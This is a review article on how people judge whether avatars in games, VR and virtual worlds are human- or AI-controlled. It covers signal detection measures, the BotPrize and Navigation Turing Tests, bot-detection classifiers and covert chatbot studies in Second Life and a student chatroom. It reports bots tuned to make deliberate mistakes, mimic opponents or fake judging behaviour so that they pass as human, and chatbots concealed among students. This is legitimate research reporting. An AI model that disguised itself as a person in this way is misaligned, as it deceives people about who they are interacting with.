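# Do people take AI-driven avatars for human players or for non-player characters?

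## What people judge when they meet an avatar, and how the judgement is measured

Shared virtual worlds are computer-generated places that several people occupy at once, such as multiplayer games, social platforms like Second Life and Roblox, and meeting rooms in virtual reality (VR). Each participant has an avatar, a body that the others can see. A person controls a human-driven avatar in real time, while software controls an AI-driven avatar. That software may be a fixed script, a policy learned from data or a language model. Many papers reserve "avatar" for human-controlled bodies and call software-controlled ones "agents", but people in these worlds often don't know which kind they have met.

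*Behavioral Cues of Humanness in Complex Environments* (2020) reports an experiment at George Mason University in which each participant played the wilderness survival game *Don't Starve Together* with one co-player for half an hour, with chat turned off, and then had to say whether the co-player was human or AI. One participant saw the co-player walk straight off at the start of the session, and reasoned afterwards that a person would have tried to find out whether a stranger was hostile or friendly. The reasoning is sensible, but human players wander off too. A third of the participants whose co-player was another student mentioned too little social contact when they explained their verdict.

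### Who controls the avatar, and what place it holds

The actual controller is the person or software that moves the avatar. The disclosed controller is the one that the operator or experimenter tells users is moving it, and the perceived controller is the one that users believe is moving it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, make the same distinction between actual, disclosed and perceived agency, and point out that each can differ from the others. An experiment by von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010), in *It doesn't matter what you are!*, relied on such a difference. All 83 participants talked to the same animated woman on a screen, and software produced her listening behaviour. The experimenters told half of the participants this. They told the other half that she copied the head and body movements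 of another participant in a different room, and they gave her a recorded human voice to make the story believable.

Even the actual controller can be hard to classify as human or computer, because much of the software in this literature involves a person in some way. In that experiment, a researcher pressed one button to start each of the figure's questions and another to make it nod when the participant had finished an answer. In the VR study by Zhang and colleagues, the "computer-controlled" stretches were recordings of a human performer, which an experimenter started at the right moments.

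The question "Is that a human player or an NPC?" adds a further complication because it combines control and role. A non-player character (NPC) is a software-run figure that the world's operator supplies and that does not take a player's place. A bot is software that takes a place a player would normally hold.

| | Holds a player's place | Belongs to the world |
|---|---|---|
| **A person controls it** | Human player | Character that staff, an actor or an experimenter plays live |
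| **Software controls it** | Bot | NPC |

Asking people "human or AI?" may produce different answers from asking "player or NPC?" about the same avatar, because software can control a player's avatar and a person can control an NPC. In *Don't Starve Together*, software runs the rabbits and giant spiders, and nobody mistakes them for players. The AI co-players in the George Mason experiment, however, took the role of a second player and used the body of Woodie, one of the game's playable characters. Someone who called Woodie "a player" would have been right about the role and wrong about the controller. Live characters, which a person can control, are rarer. Zhang and colleagues describe a system for VR shows and professional training in which figures follow recorded behaviour until a human operator takes one over. A person who says nothing and keeps to a routine also behaves much as people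 expect an NPC to behave, and in the George Mason experiment more than half of the human co-players were judged to be AI.

### Two theories of what the belief does

Psychologists began studying who people think controls a virtual figure because they wanted to know why people behave socially towards such figures at all. In Jim Blascovich's threshold model of social influence, as von der Pütten and colleagues describe it, people respond socially once "social verification", their sense of being in meaningful communication with somebody, crosses a threshold. That sense depends on how far they believe the figure represents a real person and on its behavioural realism, meaning how closely it behaves like a person in the same situation. Users who believe a person is in control will therefore respond socially even to a crude figure, while those who believe software is in control will do so only if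 the figure's behaviour is realistic enough. Blascovich and Beall (2010) later used a four-factor version of the model in *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing*.

The rival account gives belief almost no role. Reeves and Nass, in *The Media Equation* (1996), argued that people treat computers, television and other media as real people and places. They repeated classic social-psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. In one, people rated a computer more highly when that computer asked how it had done than when a different computer asked, just as they would spare a person's feelings. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, reported that even people who knew computers well applied to them the rule that praise of others is more valid than praise of oneself. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, attributed this to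 habit. Cues such as natural language or turn-taking set off social routines, and people do not stop to ask whether the routines fit. The theory holds that people respond this way without mistaking computers for people, so someone can be polite to a figure while certain that it is software. The participants denied treating the machine socially and thought that doing so would be inappropriate.

The two accounts predict different results when an experiment separately varies what people believe they face and how realistically it behaves. On the threshold model, social responses should drop only when people believe they face software and it behaves unrealistically. The media equation in its plain form predicts no difference between the four conditions, as long as each contains some social cues. A revised form, which von der Pütten and colleagues drew from remarks by Nass and Moon, predicts that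 more humanlike behaviour brings stronger social responses whatever people believe.

In their own test of this kind, the animated woman either nodded as the participant spoke or merely blinked, breathed and shifted posture. Belief affected one measure. People who thought they were talking to software reported more feelings such as fear and shame. Behaviour affected three measures, most clearly the length of people's answers, which averaged 226 words in total when the figure nodded and 119 when it did not. The threshold model requires an interaction between belief and behaviour, and the experiment found none. That favours the revised media equation, though with about 20 people in each condition the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of belief. The figure also spoke with a human voice throughout, so perhaps even its unresponsive version was realistic enough to cross the threshold.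 Meta-analyses have since found effects of belief, though not on every kind of measure.

Neither theory predicts how often people will identify the controller correctly, but both matter for what researchers can infer from behaviour. If people respond a certain way to anything with a face and a voice, researchers cannot use that response to tell whom they think they are dealing with.

### Ways of recording the judgement

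The most common measure is a forced choice. A judge may meet one avatar and label it human or AI, as in *Don't Starve Together*, or meet two and pick out the human. The paired format prevents judges from calling every avatar human. It is also easier, because the judge can compare the two. In the standard statistical model, an unbiased judge who labels single avatars correctly 69% of the time would be right about 76% of the time with pairs.

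The wording of the question can affect how well people tell humans from AI. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of written answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model. They asked some people to pick the human answer and others to pick the AI answer, which are logically the same task. With answers from GPT-5, people who looked for the AI scored 0.77 on a scale where 0 is guessing, while people who looked for the human scored 0.27.

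A rating scale records how convinced people are, so it can pick up differences that labels miss. Zhang and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 ("Computer Program") to 7 ("Real Human") of the figure's speech, its non-verbal behaviour and its behaviour overall, and averaged the three. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), small groups that included AI teammates worked together by text chat. Participants could hardly tell the AI teammates from people when choosing a label, but rated them slightly lower on a seven-point scale of humanness, at 5.10 against 5.40. The two measures can also rank avatars differently. In the George Mason experiment, the more sociable of the two AI co-players had the highest average rating as a "real person", above the humans, although fewer judges labelled it human than did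 so for the humans. A rating in the middle of the scale is ambiguous, because it may mean "I cannot tell" or "partly a person", and the second would be correct for a figure controlled by a person at some times and by an AI at others.

A continuous slider records when a judgement changes. Participants in the VR study watched recordings of their own conversations and moved a slider between the two labels as their opinion changed, explaining themselves aloud. However, someone watching a replay can attend to a wrist or an eyelid in a way that someone holding a conversation cannot. The explanations also show that the same cue can lead to different conclusions. Gestures in time with speech struck many participants as human, while one found them "too good to be true".

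Unprompted remarks, such as a player typing "are you a bot?", are useful because no researcher has suggested the idea. A lack of such remarks is much harder to interpret. Von der Pütten and colleagues gave their figure a head-shake in case somebody asked "Are you fake?", and nobody did. But the instructions had told participants not to ask questions, and people may also have suspicions they are too polite or indifferent to mention.

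Researchers can record indirect behaviour, such as how far away people stand, where they look and how much they talk, without interrupting them. The dispute between the theories matters in practice here, because people may respond to a social cue while knowing what the figure is. Earlier VR experiments reviewed by von der Pütten and colleagues found that people kept a normal social distance from a software-driven figure only when its eyes followed them. In *Don't Starve Together*, the average distance between players varied with who or what actually controlled the avatar, but was not reliably related to who or what players thought controlled it. Zhang and colleagues tracked gaze and head movement and found no significant differences between their conditions. On this evidence, such measures are a poor substitute for asking people what they think controls the avatar.

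### Overt and covert tests

In an overt test, people know that some partners may be software and that they will have to say which. The George Mason experiment was overt because participants learned at the start that they would be asked. In a covert test, nobody warns them. Yan and colleagues, for example, told their 786 participants only that they would be working with other participants, let them talk for ten minutes, and then asked whether each teammate was human or AI, with "not sure" as a third option.

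A warning can make people better judges, because those who expect software look for signs of it and may set traps for it. It may also make them readier to say "AI" of everybody, including real people, which makes them more suspicious but no more accurate. Without a warning, most people presume that whoever answers them is a person. Yan and colleagues connect this with truth-default theory, which holds that people assume honesty until something triggers suspicion, and they note that telling participants about the AI would have altered the conditions they wanted to study. The same avatar could thus be taken for human by most people in a covert test and by a minority in an overt one, purely because of the warning.

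Few covert tests stay covert to the end, because participants who are offered "AI" as an answer can infer that some of the others may have been AI. In the group-chat study, participants gave that answer for 245 of 887 human teammates. One of the study's three tasks was also to invent a film plot about artificial general intelligence, which very likely made participants think about AI.

### Pass rate, sensitivity and bias

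The figure in headlines is usually the pass rate, the share of judgements in which people take an AI-driven avatar for a human. The pass rate means little without the human recognition rate, the share of judgements in which people take a human-driven avatar for a human. Suppose an AI-driven avatar has a pass rate of 50%. If the human recognition rate in the same test is 90%, the judges can tell the difference fairly well. If it is also 50%, they are doing no better than guessing. If it is only 30%, they take the AI-driven avatar for a human more often than they do the human-driven ones, so they have a mistaken idea of how people behave.

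Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, combines the two rates. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, call the separation of sensitivity from response bias its main contribution to psychology. The theory supposes that each encounter leaves the judge with an impression of some strength, here an impression of humanness, and that the judge answers "human" whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off. Real people produce stronger impressions on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. With H for the human recognition rate and F for the pass rate,

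d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart the two sets of impressions lie. It is 0 when judges cannot tell humans from AI and grows as they get better at it. Bias, c, measures where the cut-off sits. A negative c means that judges lean towards "human" whatever is in front of them, and a positive c that they lean towards "AI". In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example H is 0.9332 and F is 0.3085, which gives a d′ of 2.00 and a c of −0.50: a capable judge with a generous cut-off. Some studies, Yan and colleagues' among them, count AI as the signal to be detected. If judges have only two answers to choose from, that leaves d′ as it was and reverses the sign of c.

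The same accuracy can correspond to different values of d′. Teaching notes from the University of Birmingham give the proportion correct as 0.5 + (H − F)/2 when humans and AI are equally common in the test. A hit rate (H) of 95% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 55% therefore give an accuracy of 70%, as do rates of 70% and 30%, but d′ is about 1.5 for the first pair and 1.0 for the second.

A d′ score can be negative, and sometimes this is more than chance variation. When Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and asked it to pick the human answer, it scored −1.11. Longer answers in that set tended to come from the AI, but GPT-4 treated length as a sign of a human author.

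These measures assume that both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal spread, which Stanislaw and Todorov say only a rating task can check. They also need many judgements. Yan and colleagues computed a d′ for each participant and concluded that the average did not conceal a minority of skilled detectors, but each participant had judged only two teammates, too few to show whether anyone was skilled. The pass rate also depends on how uncertain answers are treated. Participants in that study called 358 of 685 AI teammates human, a pass rate of 52%, and 495 of 887 human teammates, a recognition rate of 56%. Excluding everyone who answered "not sure" raises these rates to 62% and 67%, but sensitivity stays close to zero either way (the published d′ is 0.117).

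A d′ near zero also doesn't prove that the software behaved just like a person. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between there being no difference and judges failing to use a difference that exists. The group chats did contain a difference, because a statistical model using the wording and timing of messages identified the AI member in 95.3% of the mixed groups of three. The model was trained on labelled examples that the participants never saw, so the comparison is slightly unfair to them, but the failure still lay with the judges and the cues they relied on.

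What a verdict of "human" is worth in an actual world depends on one more quantity, the base rate, which is the share of avatars in that space that are AI-driven. If the base rate is b, the share of AI among all the avatars that people judge human is

bF / (bF + (1 − b)H).

When judges cannot tell human-driven avatars from AI-driven ones, F equals H and the expression reduces to b, so their judgements add nothing to a count of the avatars. Where AI-driven avatars are rare, nearly every avatar judged to be human is human, even if the judges are only guessing. Experimenters set the base rate in advance, and in the group-chat study 44% of the judgements concerned AI. Visitors to a public game or platform seldom know the base rate.

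## Game bots judged on play and movement: BotPrize and the Navigation Turing Test

In a fast multiplayer game, a player usually has little to judge another avatar by except how it moves and fights. The BotPrize contest, which began in Australia in 2008, tested whether judges could use those cues to tell bots from people in a shooting game. Programmers entered the bots, and judges played against them. The contest's founder described it in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009). He adapted Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a judge question a person and a machine by text and work out which was which. Turing thought a machine that did well would in some sense be thinking, but Hingston claimed only that a successful bot would have appeared human. He wanted such bots because opponents that play superhumanly well, or repeat themselves, spoil a game.

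### The 2008 contest

The game was *Unreal Tournament 2004*, in which players run around a three-dimensional arena shooting one another, and anyone killed returns after a short delay. In each ten-minute match a judge faced one bot and one human. There were five judges, five bots and five humans, and over five rounds every judge met every bot and every human once. The humans were male computer science students of moderate skill who sat in a different room and competed for a small cash prize. They just wanted to win, unlike the human in Turing's test, who tries to help the judge.

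Hingston removed the obvious clues to which avatars were bots. Every avatar had the same body and a random name such as "player265", and chat was off. Weapons did a fifth of their normal damage so that judges had longer to watch. An interface sent the bots messages about nearby objects and players, along with a network of waypoints for navigating the map, instead of the screen view that humans had.

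After each match, the judge rated both opponents on a five-point scale from 0 to 4, where only the top rating meant "human". Judges could give that rating to both opponents or to neither. A bot needed the top rating from four of the five judges to pass. Hingston set the threshold at 80% because a human could in principle score 100% under these rules, whereas a judge who must choose between two real people will pick each only half the time.

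No bot passed. Every human's average rating (2.8 to 4.0) was higher than every bot's (0.4 to 2.4). The bots received 5 full "human" verdicts out of 25, a pass rate of 20%, and the humans received 17 out of 25, a recognition rate of 68%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3. Two of the humans also failed the test, with two "human" verdicts each, the same number as the winning bot, AMIS, from Charles University in Prague.

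An earlier test by Laird and Duchi, which Hingston summarises, had a similar outcome, with a sensitivity of about 1.4, but its judges were much readier to say "human" than the BotPrize judges. They watched recordings of the shooting game *Quake* and identified 16 of 18 humans but only 27 of 48 bots. The두 groups differed partly because the *Quake* judges answered yes or no, while the BotPrize judges could choose from three kinds of "humanlike bot".

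The judges also wrote down their reasons, and Hingston sorted these by whether they had led to a right or wrong verdict. Low aggression, missing behaviour such as never dodging, and stupid behaviour such as getting stuck on a wall came up only for bots. High aggression, good tactics and adapting to the opponent nearly always pointed to humans. Skill and predictability misled judges. One judge marked a student down because he "ran in perfect circles", and some bot makers fooled judges by programming their bots to make mistakes. Skill was a poor guide to humanness, at least among these middling players. The highest scorer of all ten was a bot that came eighth for humanness.

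Some judges' reasoning depended more on their own skill or on the game software than on how the opponent played. David Fogel, an AI researcher who described himself as a bad player, presumed that an opponent he had beaten could not be human. Another judge became invisible and concluded that an opponent who kept following him must be software. The opponent was a student who could probably see the judge's name, which the contest's modified version of the game still displayed above him.

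Playing against the avatars gave judges one advantage, the ability to set traps. John Wiese, a project manager at a defence company, found a manoeuvre specific to that map that shook off the bots, while the humans worked out what he was doing and countered it.

### A new way of voting, and two winners

No bot won in 2009, 2010 or 2011, although the bots came closer. By 2012 the organisers had moved the judging into the match. The human players were now also the judges, and everyone carried a "judging gun" for tagging opponents as human or bot. To win the grand prize, a bot had to be tagged as human half the time. According to New Atlas, the previous best score was 37.5%, in 2011.

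Two bots scored high enough to win the prize in 2012. MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, scored 52.2%, and UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin, scored 51.9%. The other four bots scored between 16.0% and 36.0%. The university announced the result under the title *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary*, which somewhat overstates what the scores show. *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, who built UT^2, reports that UT^2's score rested on 27 judgements and MirrorBot's on 23, which means they received 14 and 12 "human" tags. With one tag fewer, each bot would have scored 48% and missed the prize. Samples of this size are compatible with true pass rates from about a third to about 70%.

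New Atlas reports that the four human players scored only 41.4% on average, and that just two exceeded 50%, with a top score of 53.3%. Both winning bots passed as human more often than the average human player did. No bot or human would have met the 80% standard of 2008.

The six bots averaged about 34%, which puts sensitivity across the field at roughly 0.2, down from 1.3 in 2008. Better bots account for some of the fall. Players also tended to answer "bot", which was reasonable when six of the ten contestants were bots. The judging gun probably mattered as well, because players now had to reach a verdict during a fight. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023), a later study of how people judge movement, warns that in-game voting becomes an extra game mechanic. Some players then concentrate on the match and others on the voting, which makes the verdicts unreliable. It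 is hard to say how much of the bots' success in 2012 came from humanlike play and how much from distracted judges.

### How UT^2 and MirrorBot worked

UT^2 chose its behaviour from a ranked list. Freeing itself when stuck ranked first, followed by tasks such as collecting weapons, judging, fighting and chasing, with exploring and observing last. To explore or free itself, the bot replayed recorded paths of human players, from which Schrum and colleagues had removed the stretches where opponents were present. The team stored the recordings by nearest waypoint so that the bot could find a path close to where it stood. If the path ran out or the replay failed, the bot selected another, and where no recording existed it used ordinary route-finding.

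For combat, the team used an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many small neural networks, keeps the ones that perform best and varies them. It favoured networks that dealt damage, avoided damage and stayed clear of walls. Without limits, this process may well produce inhumanly accurate aim, so the designers made the bot less accurate when it moved faster or its target was farther away. They also had the bot pretend to judge its opponents, since a player who never fired the judging gun would have stood out.

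UT^2 addressed several of the cues judges had named in 2008, including getting stuck, perfect aim and passivity. Schrum and colleagues show that the bot got stuck less often and for less time when it used the human recordings. They don't show how much each part of the bot added to its humanness score.

MirrorBot relied far more on one idea, imitating its opponent's reactions, so a human judge facing the bot saw their own behaviour copied back. The paper *MirrorBot* argues that this mirroring made the bot seem more human. *Detecting Digital Chameleons* reports an experiment from a Stanford laboratory that suggests why it might. Pairs of people took a stripped-down Turing test with only one "degree of freedom" of behaviour. When a computer agent mimicked them, they did significantly worse than chance at picking out the other human, apparently because they took the mimicry as a sign of a person.

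Mirroring seems to exploit a single cue, but it was only one module of the bot, which also had to navigate and fight well enough not to give itself away. Mirroring is also limited in scope, because it needs a human opponent to copy and an outside observer can see who moves first.

### The Navigation Turing Test

Live contests are too slow for developers who train agents by machine learning and want each new version judged. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021), from Microsoft Research and the game studio Ninja Theory, reduced the problem to one skill, getting from one place to another. Judges watched video clips instead of encountering the avatars in a game.

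The clips came from *Bleeding Edge*, Ninja Theory's team combat game. An avatar started on an island, jumped across to the main map and ran to one of 16 possible goals. Seven people who knew the map well recorded 140 runs. The other clips showed two agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. The "symbolic" agent received a few numbers, such as its position and the direction and distance of the goal. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image of the scene. Both earned reward for approaching and reaching the goal and lost a little with every step, so they learned to be quick, but nothing in the reward encouraged them to move like people.

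Sixty Microsoft employees, in two groups of 30, each watched ten pairs of clips side by side and answered "Which video is more likely to be human?" Six pairs showed a person and an agent, and four showed the two agents. Participants picked the human over the hybrid agent 84% of the time and over the symbolic agent 77% of the time. Those scores correspond to about 76% and 70% accuracy for unbiased judges who label one clip at a time.

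People found the hybrid agent easier to tell from a human, yet they usually judged it the more human of the two agents when comparing them directly. This apparent contradiction may be due to chance, since different people judged each agent and the difference between 84% and 77% was barely significant. One group chose the hybrid in 78% of the direct comparisons and the other in 62%. Devlin and colleagues suspect that this gap arose because the other clips judges had seen changed their standard for how human an agent seemed.

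Milani and colleagues then built an agent to pass the test. They noted three faults in clips of the two earlier agents: sudden turns and wild camera swings, frequent collisions with walls, and unexpectedly slow movement. They kept the hybrid design, added a penalty for each fault and let the agent turn by finer angles, which raised its number of possible actions from 8 to 14. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each judged six pairs of clips.

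| Agent shown beside a human | Mean accuracy, Devlin and colleagues | Median accuracy, Milani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 77% (30 judges) | 83% (50 judges) |
| Hybrid | 84% (30 judges) | 83% (50 judges) |
| With penalties for the three faults | not yet built | 50% (92 judges) |

All three agents reached the goal in about the same time, so competence does not explain the difference. The modified agent passed under the criterion Milani and colleagues had proposed, which requires the confidence interval for the median to include 50%. The drop from 83% is too large to dismiss easily, but it rests on six pairs of clips, because all 92 judges saw the same ones. Having more judges makes the result for those clips more certain but does not show how people would judge the agent's other runs. The median of scores out of six is also a coarse measure, and it might not change if judges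 could spot the agent slightly more often than chance.

Judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy. On a scale where 1 meant "extremely certain" and 5 "extremely uncertain", the typical judge of the modified agent averaged 2.17, as did the typical judge of the symbolic agent, who was right five times out of six. Experience with action games, or with this one, did not predict accuracy either. Milani and colleagues suggest this is because everybody knows what walking looks like, and they expect that experience would matter in a full match.

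### Which movements people cite

After each pair, judges explained their choice. *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (Zuniga, Milani and colleagues, 2022) had examined hundreds of such explanations for an agent that people could not reliably tell from a human. In the 2023 study, two annotators labelled 395 explanations from people who had judged either the hybrid or the modified agent, using six categories: smoothness of movement, apparent goals, avoiding collisions, responding to the surroundings, intuition, and comparison with the judge's own play.

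Judges cited smoothness most often. It made up about 40% of the labels for behaviour they thought was human and about 49% of those for behaviour they thought was not. Apparent goals and response to the surroundings were the other common reasons. Judges generally described human movement as smoother, more purposeful and more responsive, and their descriptions were much the same whichever agent they had watched. This expectation helps only while the software moves more clumsily than the person. Once a designer has smoothed out the agent's movement, a judge who assumes the jerkier avatar is the agent may well mistake the human for it.

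Judges interpreted smooth movement differently. Those who were right more than 80% of the time tended to cite it as a sign of a human, while less accurate judges more often cited it as a sign of a machine. Milani and colleagues attribute the latter to a belief that AI moves perfectly. That may be so, but the two groups had largely watched different agents. At least half of the hybrid agent's judges scored above 80%, compared with no more than a quarter of the modified agent's, and people who saw a jerky agent had good reason to associate smoothness with humans.

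Judges usually took collisions as a sign of a machine, but one saw an avatar bump into a wall and readjust, and thought it was a player who had looked away for a moment. Judges had little chance to use pauses as a clue. The human players had stood still at the end of each run to stop the recording, and the researchers cut those seconds because they would have revealed which players were human.

The judges' explanations also showed that the question was ambiguous. Milani and colleagues had asked which avatar moved "more like a human would in the real world", because they wanted realistic characters and did not aim to deceive players about who was in control. Many judges seem to have answered a different question. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 were clearly about how people play video games, only 2 were clearly about how people move in real life, and the other 40 could have been either.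 The two interpretations can lead to opposite answers, since a sideways combat step called strafing is typical of someone playing at a keyboard but not of someone walking in real life. The video game interpretation is the relevant one for whether people take an avatar for a player, but the 50% result mixes the two.

### Learned agents in other games

Human judges have also come close to accepting learned agents as human in other genres. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025), a survey of the field, cites a reinforcement-learning agent for the fighting game *Street Fighter IV* that adapted to its opponent's style. On a human-likeness scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.64, the best human 0.67 and ordinary bots about 0.3. The survey also cites a finding that people judge a bot more accurately from a third-person view than from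 the bot's own first-person view, so changing the camera alone can change a bot's pass rate.

More recent work has put agents built on language models into longer games. In *Digital Player*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the games company NetEase created an agent for *Unciv*, an open-source strategy game in the style of *Civilization*, and invited a hundred players to an internal trial. The agent runs a civilisation over hundreds of turns and negotiates with the other players by text. An administrative program periodically prompts the players to score how human the agent seems. The agents did not yet have human-style usernames, which Wang and colleagues planned to add because they expected players' ratings to be biased without them. Such ratings can help developers improve an agent, but they do not give a pass rate.

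### Software as the judge

Devlin and colleagues mainly wanted to replace the human judges with a program. They trained six neural-network classifiers to label a run as human or agent. Some received only the avatar's successive positions, and others received video frames, a picture of the route from above, or a "bar code" that reduced each video frame to a single line. Because human verdicts are expensive to collect, the researchers trained the classifiers on whether a human or an agent had actually controlled each run, and used the human verdicts only to check the results. The training runs came from four of the human players and the test runs from the other three.

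On the test runs, accuracy ranged from 58% for the classifier given a view of the route from above to 85% for the two given only positions. People's scores on pairs of clips correspond to 70% to 76% on single clips, so the best classifiers were somewhat more accurate than a typical person. The majority vote of the 30 judges was more accurate still, identifying the human correctly in all twelve pairs of a human and an agent.

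When both runs came from agents, the classifiers could not predict which one people would find more human, which a developer needs to know while improving an agent. They had learned to distinguish these particular agents from these players, and the signs they used may not be the ones people notice. The two best classifiers received no information about the camera swings that viewers could see. Devlin and colleagues also advise against rewarding agents directly for fooling such a classifier, because the agents may learn to exploit its weaknesses without becoming any more human.

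Świechowski and Ślęzak had far more data, training a network on 93,195 matches of *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, a turn-based war game seen from above in which each player commands up to four soldiers. The network received the last 250 states of a match as maps of obstacles, units and health, along with running totals such as damage dealt, grenades used and harm to the player's own side. Harm to one's own side is a promising cue in this game because the developers once saw the AI shoot through one of its own soldiers to kill the last enemy and win, which human players rarely do.

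The network achieved an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of "human" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of actual humans who receive the label. An earlier model that used 20 summary figures per match scored 0.58, but it was trained on only 800 matches, so the improvement reflects more data as well as a better design. The 0.92 is an average of the scores for bots and humans. For humans alone, precision was 0.87 and recall 0.81, giving an F1 of about 0.84, so the score for bots must have been nearly perfect. In the terms used for human judges, the recognition rate was 81% and the bots' pass rate was below 1%, for a sensitivity of around 3.5.

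No human judge has come near that figure in the tests described here, but the comparison is rough because nobody asked people to judge the same matches. The network also had exact running totals for both sides, which a player does not have during a match. It had to recognize only one kind of AI, and could learn that AI's habits from tens of thousands of examples. Świechowski and Ślęzak expect that developers who improve their bots until the network classifies them as human will have to retrain it.

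The error rates also matter for games that ban bots. Nearly all players in the *Tactical Troops* data were bots, so the network could mislabel 19% of the humans and still have excellent overall results. If only 5% of a game's players were bots and the error rates stayed the same, the network would catch almost every bot, but nearly four in five of the players it flagged would be people. An operator could require stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but it would then miss more bots.

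## Undeclared software avatars in Second Life

Second Life is an online world, run by Linden Lab, where people build, shop, dance and chat, with no match to win. A visitor who wonders about another avatar can start a conversation with it. David Burden of Daden, a British chatbot company, thought this made Second Life a good place to test chatbots. In 2009 he argued that the usual Turing test is unfair to the chatbot because everyone else knows a test is under way. The judges ask trick questions and the hidden humans try to sound human, while the chatbot behaves as it would with anybody. Burden proposed a covert test instead, along with a variant in which the chatbot joins a group.

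A virtual world suited this plan because a chatbot there has a body like everyone else's and types into the same chat window. Residents also had little reason to be suspicious, because Second Life, unlike many computer games, had no characters run by software until shortly before Burden wrote. The early ones were easy to expose. *Location* (2009), a blog post about a visit to Daden's site in Second Life, includes a chat with the company's own avatar, Halo Rossini. When a visitor asked where another avatar was, Halo gave three map coordinates, where a person would more likely have said "over by the door". When asked odder questions, Halo apologized that its brain was not working properly. The visitors knew that Halo was software, so they could amuse themselves by confusing it.

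Burden was right that a warning makes a test harder for software to pass, but it also makes it harder for people to pass as human. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* presents transcripts from tests at Bletchley Park in June 2012 in which judges took hidden humans for machines. A chatbot's makers can also prepare it for a test they know is coming. *React to This (RTT)* (2025) describes Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that convinced 33% of the judges at a University of Reading event in 2014. Its makers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused gaps in its knowledge and its English. The larger problem with Burden's proposal is that a covert test shows whether it occurs to people that they might be dealing with software, and someone who never thinks of this may still be able to tell software from a human.

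### The Loyola Marymount test

Gilbert and Forney (2015), in *Can avatars pass the Turing test?*, put Burden's idea into practice in Second Life. Fifty people talked to a chatbot-controlled avatar, and 39 of them (78%) did not identify it as a chatbot. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%.

David disclosed in *78% “pass” rate in a modified version of the Turing Test*, the forum post announcing the result, that Daden had supplied both the idea and the chatbot engine. Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles designed the test, wrote the bot, ran the sessions and analysed the results. This division of labour gives some protection against a company evaluating its own work. One reply asked that anyone quoting the percentage also mention that people had not known a bot might be present, and so had no reason to question anyone.

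A later overt test shows why the request was reasonable. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants chatted with a partner for five minutes and then said whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real humans 67%, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 22%. The Second Life chatbot scored higher than both GPT-4 and the real humans, much more likely because people had not been warned that it might be software than because it was more convincingly human.

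The meaning of the 78% also depends on how the 39 people were counted. Burden's team describes them as people who did not identify the avatar as a chatbot. That group would include anyone who answered "human" to the direct question "Was that a human or a computer?" It would also include anyone who described the conversation in their own words without mentioning software, even though they never said whether they thought the avatar was human. The timing of a direct question matters too, because asking it halfway through would turn the rest of the conversation into an overt test.

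A second uncertainty is how often people in the same situation would have taken a human-driven avatar for human. Burden and his company quote the 78% without this figure. If it were 95%, sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.9, which is modest but real. If it were only 78%, sensitivity would be zero. The covert group chats that Yan and colleagues studied showed that it isn't safe to assume unwarned people recognise nearly every human.

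More than one in five participants (11 people) identified the chatbot, although nobody had given them a reason to look for software. There was no human comparison, however, so some of the 11 might have said the same of a stilted human.

### A chatbot among students

*Cyber Enigmas?* (Savin-Baden, Bhakta and Burden, 2016) describes the group version of Burden's test, which the University of Worcester ran in a text chatroom rather than in Second Life. Over three one-hour sessions in a week, 42 students worked on a problem scenario in groups of four or five, each with a human facilitator and a chatbot posing as another student. The researchers told the students that they were studying how well this kind of online learning works. Four or five weeks later, they ran a second week with a new scenario and this time told the students that a chatbot might be taking part.

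In the first week, no student mentioned software, which Burden has called a 100% deception rate. But the students had noticed something was wrong. When 31 of them rated their fellow group members on nine criteria, they scored the chatbot significantly below the humans on six, including participation, collaboration and sharing information. The gap was widest for engagement in discussion.

The Worcester students explained the chatbot's odd behaviour as the traits of a person. Tim thought that English might not be the other student's first language, because everything he wrote was correct but not how Tim would have put it. The chatbot was called Nikos in at least one group, and a Greek name may have encouraged that idea. Daniel took it for someone "very obnoxious, very ignorant" who repeated himself in pedantic spelling and ignored the others. Lynn liked Nikos. She thought he was shy, as she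 was, and that the two of them had done most of the work. Savin-Baden and colleagues suggest that people who see themselves in an agent may be less likely to detect it, though their only evidence is Lynn's case. The students came up with these explanations themselves, whereas Goostman's makers had to invent a foreign teenager to cover their program's failings.

### Why silence is not belief

A student who says nothing about software may have decided that Nikos was a person, kept a suspicion quiet or never thought about it. In the Worcester study, researchers interviewed eight students before revealing the chatbot. A few had wondered about a technical fault, but none had considered a chatbot. It seems, then, that they took it for granted that a person was typing, rather than deciding so or hiding a suspicion. They focused on working out what kind of person it was.

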